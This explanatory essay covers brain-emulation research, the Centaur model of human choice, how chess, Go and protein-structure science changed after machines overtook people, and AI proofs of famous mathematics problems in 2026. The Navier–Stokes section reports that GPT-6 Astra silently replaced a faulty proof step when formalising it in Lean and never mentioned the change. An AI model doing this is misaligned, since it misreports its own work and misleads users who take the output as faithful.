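In 2014 hundreds of neuroscientists signed an open letter criticizing the project's narrow aims and its management. *The fly in the digital machine* (2026) puts the number at 750. The project then changed its leadership and moved most of its effort into tools that other researchers could use. It ended in 2023 after costing about €600 million. It produced a detailed atlas of the human brain, an online platform called EBRAINS for sharing data and running models, computers with brain-inspired hardware, and models of individual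 patients' brains that doctors were testing for planning epilepsy surgery.

These are useful, but they don't include a working simulation of a human brain or a theory of how one thinks. *The fly in the digital machine* reasonably treats the project as a warning about optimistic timetables in neuroscience. The project is much weaker evidence that the goal is impossible, because in 2013 nobody had a complete wiring diagram of even a fly's brain. Simulations have since come close to the size of a human brain, but running billions of model neurons doesn't help much if nobody knows how to connect them. Zanichelli and colleagues class these simulations as feasibility tests that use greatly simplified neurons.

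### From a fly's wiring to its behaviour

In 2024, *Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain* presented a map of an adult fruit fly's brain, with about 139,000 neurons and 50 million synapses. The paper acknowledges that one could reasonably refuse to call the map a connectome, because it leaves out the nerve cord, roughly the fly's spinal cord. Other teams have since mapped the brain and cord together.

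In *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024) turned an earlier version of the map into a working model of 127,400 neurons. Every neuron follows the same simple rule. It rests at −52 millivolts, signals from other neurons raise or lower its voltage, the voltage leaks back towards its resting level, and the neuron fires if it reaches −45. The number of synapses between neurons came from the map, and software had predicted which neurons excite others and which inhibit them. The modellers had to choose only one number, the effect of a single synapse, and took the rest from earlier studies.

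The researchers tested the model mainly on how a fly extends its proboscis to feed. In one experiment, they used light to switch on 106 types of neuron in living flies. The model had predicted that 11 types would make the proboscis extend, and 10 of them did. It had predicted that the other 95 would have no effect, but four of them also made the proboscis extend. The model was therefore right about 101 of the 106 types. Always guessing "no effect" would have been right for 92 types, but would have missed all 14 that had an effect.

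Of the 164 predictions that Shiu and colleagues could test, 91% were correct, or 84% without that experiment. The model's behaviour depended on the wiring. With the real map, stimulating the sugar-sensing neurons always activated a motor neuron for feeding, but when the modellers shuffled the connection strengths, it did so in only 1 of 100 simulations. The model also predicted that one group of taste neurons suppresses feeding, although earlier work had suggested that these neurons attract flies to weak salt solutions. Experiments on real flies confirmed the prediction.

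This looks much better than the worm result, partly because the test was easier. Shiu and colleagues mostly asked whether particular neurons would be active or would affect feeding or grooming, while Randi and colleagues asked how strongly thousands of pairs would respond. Feeding and grooming also depend on fairly short, well-studied pathways from sense organ to muscle. The model does worst on neurons that use neuropeptides or inhibit others. Its neurons are silent until something excites them, so it can't show what happens when inhibiting one neuron frees another to fire.

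Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024), in *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, added information about what a circuit is for. They modelled 45,669 neurons of 64 types in the part of the visual system that detects movement. Using the wiring reduced the number of unknown values describing how individual neurons and synapses behave from more than a million to 734. Lappalainen and colleagues set these values by gradient descent, training 50 copies of the network to judge movement in film clips without using any recordings from a fly.

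They then compared the networks with 26 earlier studies of real flies. Biologists already knew whether each of 32 cell types responds more to light getting brighter or dimmer, and the networks' typical prediction was right for all 32. But in some networks, cells that should detect upward movement detected downward movement instead. These networks still did the task almost as well, with an average error of 5.316 compared with 5.297. A model can therefore have the right wiring and perform well but still have the wrong mechanism, so recordings from real flies are needed to tell the difference.

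Some researchers have used the map to explain a circuit as well as to predict its activity. Seung (2024), in *Predicting visual function by interpreting a neuronal wiring diagram*, worked out from the wiring alone that six types of cell belong to a circuit for seeing shapes and respond to lines at particular angles. Kyllmann and Keesey (2026), in *Connectomes*, report that recordings have since confirmed the role of three of the six types. They also describe two types of neuron that can each shut off the other's source of input. This arrangement suggested that the neurons act as a switch controlling how a fly reacts to fly-sized objects, and experiments on aggressive flies supported the idea. These are full explanations, but of small circuits rather than the whole fly. Kyllmann and Keesey consider wiring diagrams necessary but not sufficient for understanding a nervous system.

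### The cubic millimetre of mouse brain

Mammal brains are far harder to map. In 2025 the MICrONS collaboration published a map of one cubic millimetre of a mouse's visual cortex, about 0.2% of its brain, with about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses. The researchers had already recorded the activity of many of these neurons while the mouse watched films, so they could compare what a cell responds to with how it connects.

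The table compares progress in mapping nervous systems with progress in recording from them, using mostly Zanichelli and colleagues' figures.

| Animal | Neurons | Mapped at the level of synapses | Neurons recorded at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worm | About 300 | All, in several individuals | About half |
| Young zebrafish | About 100,000 | Whole brain imaged, with checking under way | About 80% of the brain |
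| Fruit fly | About 139,000 in the brain | Whole brain | Tens of thousands |
| Mouse | About 70 million | About 0.2% of the brain | About 1 million |
| Human | About 86 billion | About one cubic millimetre, mostly unchecked | Tiny samples from patients |

Mapping has become much cheaper. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that each neuron in the original worm diagram cost about $16,500 in today's money, compared with about $100 in recent zebrafish projects. At $100 per neuron, mapping a mouse brain would cost about $7 billion and a human brain about $8.6 trillion. The cost would currently be higher because mammals' neurons are larger and harder to trace.

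Recording brain activity may be a more lasting obstacle. Researchers can take years to image a preserved brain, but they have to record from a living one while it works, without damaging it. Zanichelli and colleagues expect recording every neuron in a mammal's brain to remain extremely difficult for the foreseeable future. They propose learning how structure determines activity in small animals, then using that knowledge to infer the activity that can't be recorded in larger ones. This would require discovering rules that hold across species, which goes beyond copying a brain.

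### The fly that a company said it had uploaded

In early March 2026, the start-up Eon Systems presented a virtual fly. According to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*, the company had connected a model of more than 125,000 neurons to a fly's body in a physics simulator. Its chief executive, Michael Andregg, called it "a real uploaded animal" (quoted in Mindplex's *So has a fruit fly been uploaded?*, 2026).

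Whether it deserves that name depends on more than how it moves. Zanichelli and colleagues call a model a *simulation* if it gives the same outputs as the original, and an *emulation* if it also produces them through the same internal causes. Their example of a simulation is a language model trained on somebody's diary. If you asked it about a childhood event that the diary doesn't mention, it would probably make something up. An emulation of the writer would remember the event or say it couldn't.

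Eon's video showed only outputs. The company later explained in a blog post that it had combined existing models of the fly's brain and body, but this didn't satisfy its critics. *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* asks how the brain could control the body when nothing seemed to represent the nerve cord between them. Carboncopies' *The risk of "Science by Press Release" in the brain emulation community* warns that viral posts like these let astonishing claims escape scientific scrutiny, and calls for agreed tests of success. Shiu, who now works at Eon, has published good evidence for a model of the fly's brain, but it concerns the activity of feeding and grooming circuits and doesn't show that the model can control a whole animal.

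*The digital sphinx* answers the claim with a deliberately absurd experiment. The researchers connected a model of a worm's nervous system to a virtual fly's body and trained the combination with reinforcement learning until it moved like a fly. No such animal exists, so lifelike movement isn't enough to show that a brain model is correct. Eon's video is therefore almost no evidence that its model is right, though the experiment doesn't prove the model wrong. Eon plans to emulate a mouse's brain within two years, according to *The fly in the digital machine*, although nobody has yet mapped more than a tiny part of one.

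### Centaur and the prediction of human choices

The same problem arises for models of human behaviour. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz and colleagues (2025) created a model called Centaur by further training Meta's language model Llama 3.1 on the results of 160 psychology experiments. They wrote out the experiments in ordinary language, including more than 10 million choices by over 60,000 people.

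Binz and colleagues kept back the data from about a tenth of the participants and had Centaur predict what those people chose. They scored its predictions with −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the choice a person actually made. Engineers use the same penalty to train language models. Centaur's average penalty was 0.44, compared with 0.56 for psychologists' models of particular tasks and 0.58 for Llama without the extra training. Those penalties correspond to typical probabilities of about 64%, 57% and 56%. Centaur also predicted choices fairly well when they changed the story around a task, gave people three options instead of two, or used logic problems unlike anything in its extra training.

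Binz and colleagues present Centaur as a step towards a unified theory of cognition. *Centaur: A model without a theory* accepts that Centaur predicted people's responses better than existing models in 159 of the 160 experiments, and praises the collection of data, but disputes that either amounts to a theory. In Science (2025), critics pointed out that Centaur gives superhuman reaction times and can recall far more digits than people, most of whom can repeat only about seven. A theory of memory should explain that limit. If Centaur predicts people's choices without having anything like their memory, it probably doesn't arrive at those choices the way people do.

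Sailors used tables to predict the tides long before Newton explained them with gravity. The tables worked in the ports where people had kept records, but nobody could have used them to predict the tides on a planet with two moons. Centaur can generalise somewhat beyond its training data, since it coped with altered tasks, but how far is uncertain. Whalen reports in *Groundbreaking new AI trained on psychology studies can predict human behavior* that most of its data came from educated people in industrialised Western countries, and Binz says that other researchers still need to test it.

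### Why explanation lags behind

Predictions are easier to score than explanations. Every choice that Centaur predicts produces a number that gradient descent can use to improve the model automatically. Nobody has a similar score for how well a theory explains something. Jonas and Kording needed to already know how the chip worked to see that their methods had failed. Mapping is also easier to speed up than explanation, because better microscopes and software can do more of the same work for less money. So it isn't surprising that researchers can now predict a good deal about flies and people, and map the wiring of a whole fly's brain, but can explain only parts of what either does.

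The worm partly supports Allen and Greaves's complexity brake. After biologists mapped its synapses, they found a second signalling system that the map doesn't show, with 461 known pairings of neuropeptides and receptors. But the field has also been small and short of tools. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation. Biologists first used light to control a worm's neurons in 2005, nearly two decades after White published the wiring. The measurements by Randi and colleagues depended on that technique. Slow progress under these conditions is weak evidence about what people could eventually understand, especially since researchers have already explained some circuits in the fly.

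AI is now one of the main tools in this work. Neural networks trace neurons through stacks of microscope images and correct many mistakes people used to fix by hand, which is a large part of why mapping has become cheaper. Lappalainen and colleagues could not have set their 734 unknown numbers without the methods engineers use to train AI. If superintelligence requires a theory of human intelligence, people won't have to find it alone, because much weaker machines can already help. But that help may be another model that nobody understands, and interpretability researchers would then have to explain the model before anybody could use it to explain a brain.

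Binz and colleagues tried to get around this difficulty. They asked another language model, DeepSeek-R1, to suggest how people choose between two products after seeing experts' ratings, and they turned its suggestion into a simple mathematical model. Then they looked for choices that Centaur could predict and the simple model could not, which showed where the explanation was incomplete. After they revised it, the simple model predicted people's choices about as well as Centaur did, and a person could read it and see why it made its predictions. The model covers one small kind of decision, and the researchers still had to decide how to revise it.

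## Chess, Go and protein structure after machines overtook people

Machines have outplayed people at chess for about twenty years and at Go for about ten. Since 2021, structural biologists, who work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins, have had a program that accurately predicts many of those shapes. If superior machines exclude people from a field, these three fields should show signs of it.

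### When machines overtook chess and Go players

IBM's Deep Blue lost a match to the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1996 and won the rematch in May 1997. Kasparov and his successor Vladimir Kramnik still drew matches with other programs in 2002 and 2003. In 2006 Kramnik lost 4–2 to the program Deep Fritz, and since then grandmasters who play top programs have usually needed a starting advantage.

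The change was quicker in Go. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players of his generation, 4–1 in a match that ended on 15 March 2016. In May 2017 it beat Ke Jie, then the top-ranked player, 3–0. Programs of similar strength soon became available to anyone with a good computer.

People kept playing both games. Chess.com, the largest chess website, passed 100 million registered members in December 2022. That shows chess survived 25 years of people losing to computers, though not that computers made it more popular, since many of the accounts are inactive and the pandemic and the television series *The Queen's Gambit* brought in many new players. Computer analysis tends to find fewer mistakes in recent world championship matches than in older ones, but players now prepare their openings with computers, so some of the good moves were found by computers rather than by the players.

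Soon after his defeat, Lee said AlphaGo had made him realise that "I must study Go more". But he retired in 2019, explaining that even the top human player could no longer be the best.

### How professional Go changed

Most professionals did what Lee first said he would do. *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) examined more than 5.8 million moves by professionals between 1950 and 2021. It used only the first 60 moves of each game, because earlier research suggested that people learn from AI mainly in that part of the game.

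They measured the quality of players' moves with KataGo, a Go program much stronger than any professional. For each position, KataGo chose its own move and estimated the player's chance of winning after that move and after the one the player made. The player's move scored 100 minus the difference between the two estimates, in percentage points. If the chance of winning was 55% after KataGo's move and 52% after the player's, the player's move scored 97.

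To measure novelty, Shin and colleagues found the move at which each game first departed from every earlier game in their collection, and subtracted that move's number from 60. A game that departed at move 10 therefore scored 50. Scores tend to fall over time because the number of known openings keeps growing, so players have to play more moves before departing from them.

The quality of Go players' moves barely changed for 66 years, then rose sharply after 2016, as did their novelty. The table shows average move quality relative to ordinary moves before AlphaGo, in percentage points of winning chance. The figures are calculated from the study's statistical model and account for differences between players and between stages of the game.

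| | Before superhuman AI | After |
|---|---|---|
| The move that first departed from earlier games | −0.61 | +0.50 |
| All other moves | 0 | +0.60 |

Trying something new used to lower a professional's chance of winning by about 0.6 percentage points, and now lowers it by only about 0.1. Ordinary moves have improved by 0.6 points each. A player makes 30 of the first 60 moves, so against an opponent who had not improved, these gains would add up to roughly 18 percentage points by KataGo's estimate.

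Shin and colleagues tested in several ways whether the professionals had simply memorised the programs' moves. About 60% of the professionals' moves differed from KataGo's choice, and these improved too. Moves 21 to 50 also improved, although 99% of games have left all known sequences by move 21. Replies to an opponent who had just departed from KataGo's preferred line improved as well. The rise in novelty hardly changed when the researchers added 600,000 computer moves to the collection, dated just before AlphaGo's victory so that copied moves would no longer count as new.

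These tests don't rule out memory for general patterns, such as the early corner invasions that AI programs made popular. But recognising a pattern and using it well in a new position is a large part of understanding Go. A more serious limitation is that the study compares periods, with no group of professionals who never encountered AI. Shin and colleagues leave open whether AI caused the novelty and whether the novelty caused the better play. Still, any other cause would have to explain why play changed so much within a year or two of AlphaGo after barely changing for 66 years.

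The programs can misjudge positions too. In 2023 Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur, won 14 of 15 games against a program based on KataGo by slowly surrounding its stones without it detecting the threat. Researchers had found this weakness by training another program to search for one. Such positions are rare in professional games, so they hardly affect the study, but Pelrine's wins show that a person can still exploit a weakness in a far stronger program, at least once a computer has found it.

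### Teaching grandmasters AlphaZero's ideas

Go professionals had to work out for themselves why the programs' moves were good. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tried to directly teach chess players concepts that AlphaZero had learned and human players lacked. AlphaZero is a DeepMind program that learned chess by playing itself, without seeing any human games. Even so, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) found in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* that many human chess concepts emerged in its neural network as it trained.

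Their method had four main steps.

1. *Comparing plans.* AlphaZero chooses a move by exploring a branching tree of possible continuations. The researchers took the continuation it rated best and compared it with others that it rated worse.
2. *Finding what sets the better plan apart.* In each position, the activity in a layer of the network is a long list of numbers, *z*. The researchers looked for a list of weights, *v*, such that multiplying each number by its weight and adding up the results gives at least as high a total on the better continuation as on the worse one, at every step. (They reversed the comparison for plans that work by avoiding something.) Among the lists that passed, they chose the one with the smallest weights overall, which tends to set most of them to zero.
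3. *Testing whether the concept is teachable.* They trained another AI system on positions that illustrated the concept and kept the concept only if this helped the system to play such positions.
4. *Testing whether it is new.* They kept only concepts containing information that was present in the network's activity for AlphaZero's games but not for human games.

Suppose *z* had only two numbers, (3, 1) on the better continuation and (1, 4) on the worse one. The weights (1, 0) would pass, because they give totals of 3 and 1. The concept would then be whatever the first number represents.

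In one example, White's queen and rooks are well placed to attack Black's weakened king, and most players would continue the attack by capturing with a rook. AlphaZero instead moves the queen back and regroups on the other side of the board. This plan is slow and relieves the pressure on the king, but it is the only one that keeps White's advantage.

In the teaching experiment, four top grandmasters, including former and current world champions, tried to solve positions illustrating several concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then tried new positions based on the same concepts. All four found AlphaZero's moves more often after the teaching than before, and their comments suggested that they understood its plans.

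The teaching didn't always succeed, and the study's preprint, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), describes a case where it failed. One difficulty is that the grandmasters learned from examples without being told the idea behind them. A chess position usually contains several ideas, so a player can learn the wrong one from the examples.

This is the most direct test so far of whether people can learn something new from a superior system, and it seems they can. But it involved only four players, all among the best in the world, and with so few it is hard to tell whether they learned a concept or got used to a type of puzzle. The score also measured agreement with AlphaZero rather than games won.

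Before showing any concepts to grandmasters, Schut and colleagues discarded those that another AI system couldn't learn. Their method could also find only concepts that a weighted sum can express. Their result therefore shows that people can learn some of what AlphaZero discovered, but not how much of it. David Deutsch, who thinks people can understand anything, would expect better methods to make the rest teachable. Someone who agrees with Colin McGinn could reply that the limits of human understanding would show up in the discarded concepts.

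### What AlphaFold 2 solved

In structural biology, a machine overtook people at a task that other scientists depend on. A protein is a chain of small molecules called amino acids. The chain folds into a shape that largely determines what the protein does. *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science* (Hill and Stein, 2026) reports that finding one protein's structure by experiment can take months or years and cost around $100,000. Biologists have found about 130,000 different structures this way since the 1970s, but they know the amino acid sequences of hundreds of millions of proteins.

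Since 1994 computational biologists have competed every two years to predict protein structures that experimenters have found but not yet published. Scores run up to 100, and the judges treat 90 as equivalent to an experimental result. The winning team's average rarely exceeded 40 before 2018, when DeepMind's first AlphaFold reached nearly 60. AlphaFold 2 reached nearly 90 in 2020. DeepMind published 365,000 predicted structures in July 2021 and more than 200 million a year later. *The transformative impact of AI-enabled AlphaFold 3* reports that the number of human proteins with no structural information fell from 5,027 to 29.

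The people AlphaFold 2 most clearly overtook were its competitors, and not all of them left the field. Hill and Stein cite research by Gabriel Cavalli finding that prediction labs run by life scientists hired more computer scientists after the first AlphaFold. David Baker, whose lab had long been among the leaders in prediction, shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry with two of AlphaFold's developers. He received his share for designing new proteins.

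AlphaFold 2 predicts a protein's final shape, but it doesn't explain how the chain of amino acids folds into it. A chain of 100 amino acids has about 10⁴⁷ possible shapes, and trying 10¹³ of them every second would take more than 10²⁶ years. Real proteins often fold in less than a second, so folding can't be a random search through those shapes. Like AlphaFold 2, Centaur can predict an outcome, in its case people's choices, without explaining the process that produces it.

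Proteins also move and change shape as they work. Kohli (2026), in *Unlocking Scientific Intuition & Reasoning at Digital Speed*, names these movements and the functions of proteins as open problems. He is a vice president at Google DeepMind, so he has no reason to understate what AlphaFold achieved. *Exploring the Power of Machine Learning in Analysing Protein–Protein Sequences* lists another open problem, the chemical changes that cells make to proteins after building them. According to *High-resolution protein modeling through Cryo-EM and AI*, large assemblies of proteins and regions with no fixed shape are also still difficult.

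Even the static predictions contain mistakes. Hill and Stein describe a comparison of about 100 predicted structures with experimental ones, in which roughly 10% of the amino acids that AlphaFold placed "very confidently" were in the wrong position.

### Experiments after AlphaFold

Biologists kept doing slow, expensive experiments to find protein structures after free predictions were released in July 2021, according to a working paper by Hill and Stein that hasn't yet been peer-reviewed. The rate of new deposits in the Protein Data Bank, where researchers deposit the structures they find, didn't fall in the nearly three years after the release. More than 60% of the deposits near the end of that period used data collected after the release, so they weren't just left over from earlier projects. The leading journals also went on publishing experimental structures at about the same rate.

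Hill and Stein point out that tenured scientists may keep doing what they are trained to do even when it has become less useful. But experiments can answer questions that AlphaFold 2 doesn't, such as what shape a protein takes with a drug attached.

The predictions have also made experiments easier. Most experimenters grow a crystal of the protein, fire X-rays at it and work backwards from the resulting pattern. This last step is much quicker if they can start from the known structure of a similar protein, but the least-studied proteins had no such structure. By early 2024, when experimenters used this shortcut on those proteins and reported their starting structure, it was an AlphaFold prediction more than half the time. *AlphaFold two years on* (2024) found that, by January 2023, about 850 deposited structures were connected with papers that used AlphaFold.

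Researchers disagree about how much experimenters have changed which proteins they study. Hill and Stein found almost no overall shift towards proteins that AlphaFold predicts badly, but they cite a 2026 study by Qian that found a shift away from very well-predicted proteins within narrow classes. In *AI predictions and the expansion of scientific frontiers* (2026), Sun, Choi and Yin tracked 245,396 deposited structures and found that a long decline in the study of novel proteins stopped after AlphaFold 2.

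Google DeepMind (2025) reports a larger effect from an Innovation Growth Lab analysis, in which researchers who used AlphaFold 2 submitted over 40% more novel experimental structures. This is consistent with the flat total because it concerns only AlphaFold's users and only novel structures. But the 40% figure may exaggerate AlphaFold's effect, because another study that Hill and Stein cite found that highly productive structural biologists were more likely to adopt AlphaFold.

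AlphaFold changed the work of other biologists more clearly. Hill and Stein compared proteins that had no experimental structure before July 2021 with proteins that already had one, for which a prediction added little. Excluding papers about structure itself, papers on the first group rose by 16 to 25% relative to the second, and by 35 to 40% in 2024. Some of this rise may come from biologists switching from the second group to the first, so the figures are good evidence that AlphaFold changed the direction of research but weaker evidence that it increased the total amount.

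An AlphaFold prediction helped the biochemist Andrea Pauli's lab study fertilisation. The lab knew that a protein called Bouncer, on the surface of zebrafish eggs, was essential for fertilisation, but not how it recognised sperm. AlphaFold predicted the structure of Tmem81, a protein whose role in reproduction was unknown. This led the team to guess that Tmem81 and two other sperm proteins form a group that recognises Bouncer, and their experiments supported the guess.

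Early drug research hasn't shown a similar rise. Hill and Stein counted published tests of whether small molecules attach to particular proteins and found no clear increase for proteins with newly predicted structures, though their estimates are imprecise and drug companies keep many results private. They suggest that a structure isn't enough, because researchers first need to know what the protein does and whether it matters in a disease. That takes experiments on cells and animals, which AlphaFold doesn't speed up much.

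Biologists also seem to need less help from computer scientists than they did at first. *The Role of AI in Facilitating Interdisciplinary Collaboration* (2025) finds that AlphaFold's effect on how often the two groups work together declined from 2022 to 2024, and attributes this to simpler tools. If that is right, AlphaFold became easier for people outside computer science to use as it improved, rather than excluding them.

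### Comparing these fields with science under a superintelligence

It is unusually easy to learn from a machine in games, because the rules never change, a program can evaluate any move in seconds, and a player who has learned the wrong lesson soon starts losing. A biologist who misunderstands a prediction, by contrast, may not find out for years.

Chess and Go players also have an audience that wants to watch people, like the marathon runners in Kempes and Krakauer's comparison. Few people would pay to watch someone determine a protein's structure, so the fact that experimenters still have a role is better evidence that scientists could keep a useful one. But experimenters kept their role partly because AlphaFold can't do experiments, and a superintelligence with control of a laboratory could do them.

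People also chose the questions these systems worked on. AlphaGo and AlphaZero played the games they were given, and AlphaFold predicted a shape for each sequence it received. Pauli's team decided that fertilisation was worth studying, noticed that Tmem81 might matter and designed the experiments. A superintelligence by Bostrom's definition would be better than people at all of this, so we can't tell from these cases what would be left for Pauli to do.

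Chess also gives a reason to be cautious about concluding from a few good years that scientists will remain useful alongside machines. The human partners in the mixed chess teams that Asimov Press describes stopped being useful only around 2017, twenty years after Deep Blue's victory, whereas structural biologists have had AlphaFold 2's predictions for only five years.

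## Mathematics since AI began solving its major problems in 2026

Between September and November 2026, AI systems solved several of the most famous problems in mathematics. Mathematics is a whole science, unlike games such as chess and Go or a single task in biology such as predicting protein structures. The table lists the main announcements and how far anyone had checked them by late November. Lean, which appears throughout, is a proof assistant, software that checks whether each step of a formally written proof follows.

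| Date | Claim | What came out with it or later | State of checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 September | OpenAI: the Navier–Stokes equations for fluids can break down | A paper and a Lean proof | The Lean proof differs from the paper, but a leading critic thinks it solves the problem |
| 6 October | OpenAI: 721 or 722 manuscripts on open problems | Lean proofs for somewhere between a third and 42% of the results | OpenAI withdrew three, and others may contain errors |
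| 26 October | OpenAI: the Kakeya conjecture is true in every dimension, and the Exponential Time Hypothesis is false | The AI's output | Experts could begin studying it |
| 26 October | OpenAI: quantum Yang–Mills theory exists | A Lean proof in November, then the remaining material on 25 November | A committee of physicists accepts the main proof, but a critic disputes what it establishes |
| 20 November | Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, working with Claude: the Riemann Hypothesis is true | A Lean proof | The Lean community certified it the next day |

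### How mathematicians use Lean

A Lean user writes the theorem and its entire proof in a formal language. A small program called the kernel then checks that every step follows from earlier steps or from a few standard axioms. This shows that the proof is valid, but not that the theorem is interesting or that it means what its author intended.

Until recently, translating an ordinary proof into Lean was slow work for experts. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* describes how quickly this changed. In May 2026 Meta claimed to have formalised 26 mathematics textbooks with AI, but the results were full of errors. In early September a swarm of Anthropic's AI agents formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, producing some 13 million lines of code, and experts accepted the formalisation. Anthropic said that by 9 November the same job took 30 hours.

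Formalisation also helps to check proofs written by people. In 2013 Harald Helfgott claimed to have proved that every odd number above 5 is the sum of three primes. His argument had problems, and the repaired version grew to more than 500 pages, which made it hard to check. A formal verification followed on 10 November 2026.

### The Navier–Stokes proof

The Navier–Stokes equations apply Newton's second law to fluids, treating a fluid as a continuous substance rather than as separate molecules. Engineers use them to design aircraft, and meteorologists use them to forecast the weather. For about 90 years, mathematicians did not know whether a fluid that starts out moving smoothly could develop a singularity, where its speed grows without limit within a finite time. Viscosity, a fluid's internal friction, tends to prevent this by smoothing out the motion.

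OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reported that a singularity can develop. In the solution, a vortex spirals inwards and stretches out like spaghetti, speeding up as it shrinks while its energy stays finite.

The problem is one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million each. The institute accepts a proof of any of four statements as a solution. According to statements A and B, a fluid with no outside force on it always keeps moving smoothly. According to C and D, the motion can break down under some smooth outside force. OpenAI's system proved C and D. In its proof, the fluid starts at rest and a smooth force acts on it, which left open whether the motion can break down with no force.

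OpenAI had been training the model since 28 August. On 1 September its researchers heard a rumour that someone had solved two of the Clay problems, and they set the model to work on all the open ones. It ran as many agents in parallel. The agents could run code, read a stored copy of the internet and message one another. Nearly 100 of them solved a similar problem about fluids without viscosity in roughly 50 hours. The researchers then moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes, gave them this solution and passed useful ideas between groups. The successful group had about 10,000 agents and finished some 88 hours after the first agents started. GPT-6 Astra, a weaker model, took another 17 hours to produce and verify the Lean proof. Smithsonian Magazine estimates that the computing probably cost millions of dollars, more than the prize, which OpenAI does not intend to claim.

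Mathematicians had made progress on the problem before the agents began. Diego Córdoba, a mathematician, told Quanta Magazine that "ten years ago, nobody believed there was a singularity for Navier-Stokes". Opinion began to shift after 2013, when Thomas Hou and Guo Luo found strong signs of one in fluids without viscosity. The rumour that prompted OpenAI's effort was about Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University, who had solved a version of that problem in which a force acts on the fluid. OpenAI acknowledges that they were first to do so. It says neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before it was published, but that it can't rule out that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models.

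### When the Lean proof and the paper differ

*Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) showed that the Lean proof is not a translation of OpenAI's paper. The Lean proof is therefore no reason to trust the paper, which is where people will probably look to learn why a fluid can break down.

They illustrate the problem with a much easier theorem: if p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1, then p(x) is never negative when x is at least −1. The theorem is true, but they gave GPT-6 Astra a faulty proof of it and asked it to write that proof in Lean. The faulty proof factorised p(x) as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which is wrong because it gives −1 when x is 0, while p(0) is 1. The chatbot used the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1), without mentioning the change, and returned a valid Lean proof. A user who saw only that Lean had accepted the proof might conclude that the original argument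 was sound.

The Navier–Stokes paper and its Lean code differ in more technical ways. One lemma in the paper bounds a function's first *m* derivatives using *m* + 4 derivatives of another function. The closest Lean theorem needs *m* + 5, so it is weaker. The paper and the Lean code also give different bounds for an effect of the fluid's pressure, using different arguments.

This happens because the AI stops as soon as Lean accepts its proof. It starts with a correct formal statement of the theorem and an ordinary written proof, and uses the written proof as a guide to write and repeatedly revise a Lean version. Lean checks that this version proves the theorem, but nothing checks that it follows the written proof. If the written proof contains a mistake, the AI can succeed only by departing from it.

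Bastounis and colleagues do not say whether OpenAI's paper is correct. Hansen thinks the Lean code solves the Navier–Stokes problem, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*. OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs. The mismatch hardly matters to people who only want to know whether the theorem is true, but a mathematician who wants to understand it could spend months on an argument that nobody has checked.

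Bastounis and colleagues also argue that no program could translate every mathematical text faithfully, because resolving ambiguities can be even harder than the halting problem. Like Turing's theorem, this rules out a method that works for every text, but it doesn't prevent anyone from checking a particular paper, as the team did, partly by hand and partly with GPT-6 Astra's help.

### The manuscripts of 6 October

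By 21 September the model had solved more than 100 long-standing problems, according to OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*. On 6 October the company released its manuscripts all at once. OpenAI's index lists 721, according to news.at, although other reports give 722.

No journal had reviewed the manuscripts. News.at reports that about 42% of the main results had a formal proof in Lean, and that OpenAI admitted the others could contain errors. Quanta Magazine puts the share at about a third. Even by the higher figure, more than 400 manuscripts had main results that no computer had checked. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day after an internal review, according to an NYU Shanghai overview cited by news.at.

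In *Mathematics has changed. Let's act like it*, a guest post on Terence Tao's blog, the number theorist Frank Calegari (2026) calls the release of the manuscripts a watershed. He says that some of the ideas are tremendous, but that the papers are "atrociously written", fail to credit earlier work properly and are in some cases wrong.

### Kakeya, the Exponential Time Hypothesis and Yang–Mills

OpenAI announced three more results on 26 October, including a claimed proof of the Kakeya conjecture in any number of dimensions. Mathematicians had already proved it in up to three. The conjecture is about shapes that contain a needle pointing in every direction. Such a shape can have zero area or volume, but the conjecture says it still has the full dimension of the space around it, in a precise technical sense.

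The Exponential Time Hypothesis concerns a basic logic puzzle, setting *n* switches on or off to make a list of conditions true. The hypothesis is that every general method for solving it needs a number of steps that grows exponentially with *n*. OpenAI claimed to have disproved it. Even if OpenAI is right, NP-hard problems may still have no fast general method, which is the belief behind the Ingenia theorem. For example, a method that takes 2^√*n* steps would refute the hypothesis but still need about 10³⁰ steps for 10,000 switches. OpenAI released the AI's output on both problems for experts to study.

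OpenAI did not publish its third result, which concerned Yang–Mills theory. The theory describes three of the four fundamental forces, and physicists have tested its predictions with great accuracy. To solve the Clay problem, mathematicians must prove that the theory exists, meaning that it makes sense as exact mathematics, and that it has a "mass gap", which implies that it predicts no massless particles. OpenAI said it had proved existence, but it gave the 1,147-page proof to a committee of five physicists. OpenAI's own advisory group of mathematicians called for the proof's immediate release, according to the blog post *Secret Unified Physics Slop*.

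On 10 November the committee said it was satisfied. According to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*, it published the Lean proof, which has about a million lines, but withheld the written one, which its members did "not claim to fully understand". Two weeks later, *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026) explained that the Lean theorem OpenAI first offered was slightly too weak to show that the theory was Yang–Mills theory. The committee wrote stronger tests, which the proof passed, and found that OpenAI's material did not properly credit earlier work. By then there had been many complaints about the secrecy, so the committee released everything else it had, marked as unassessed.

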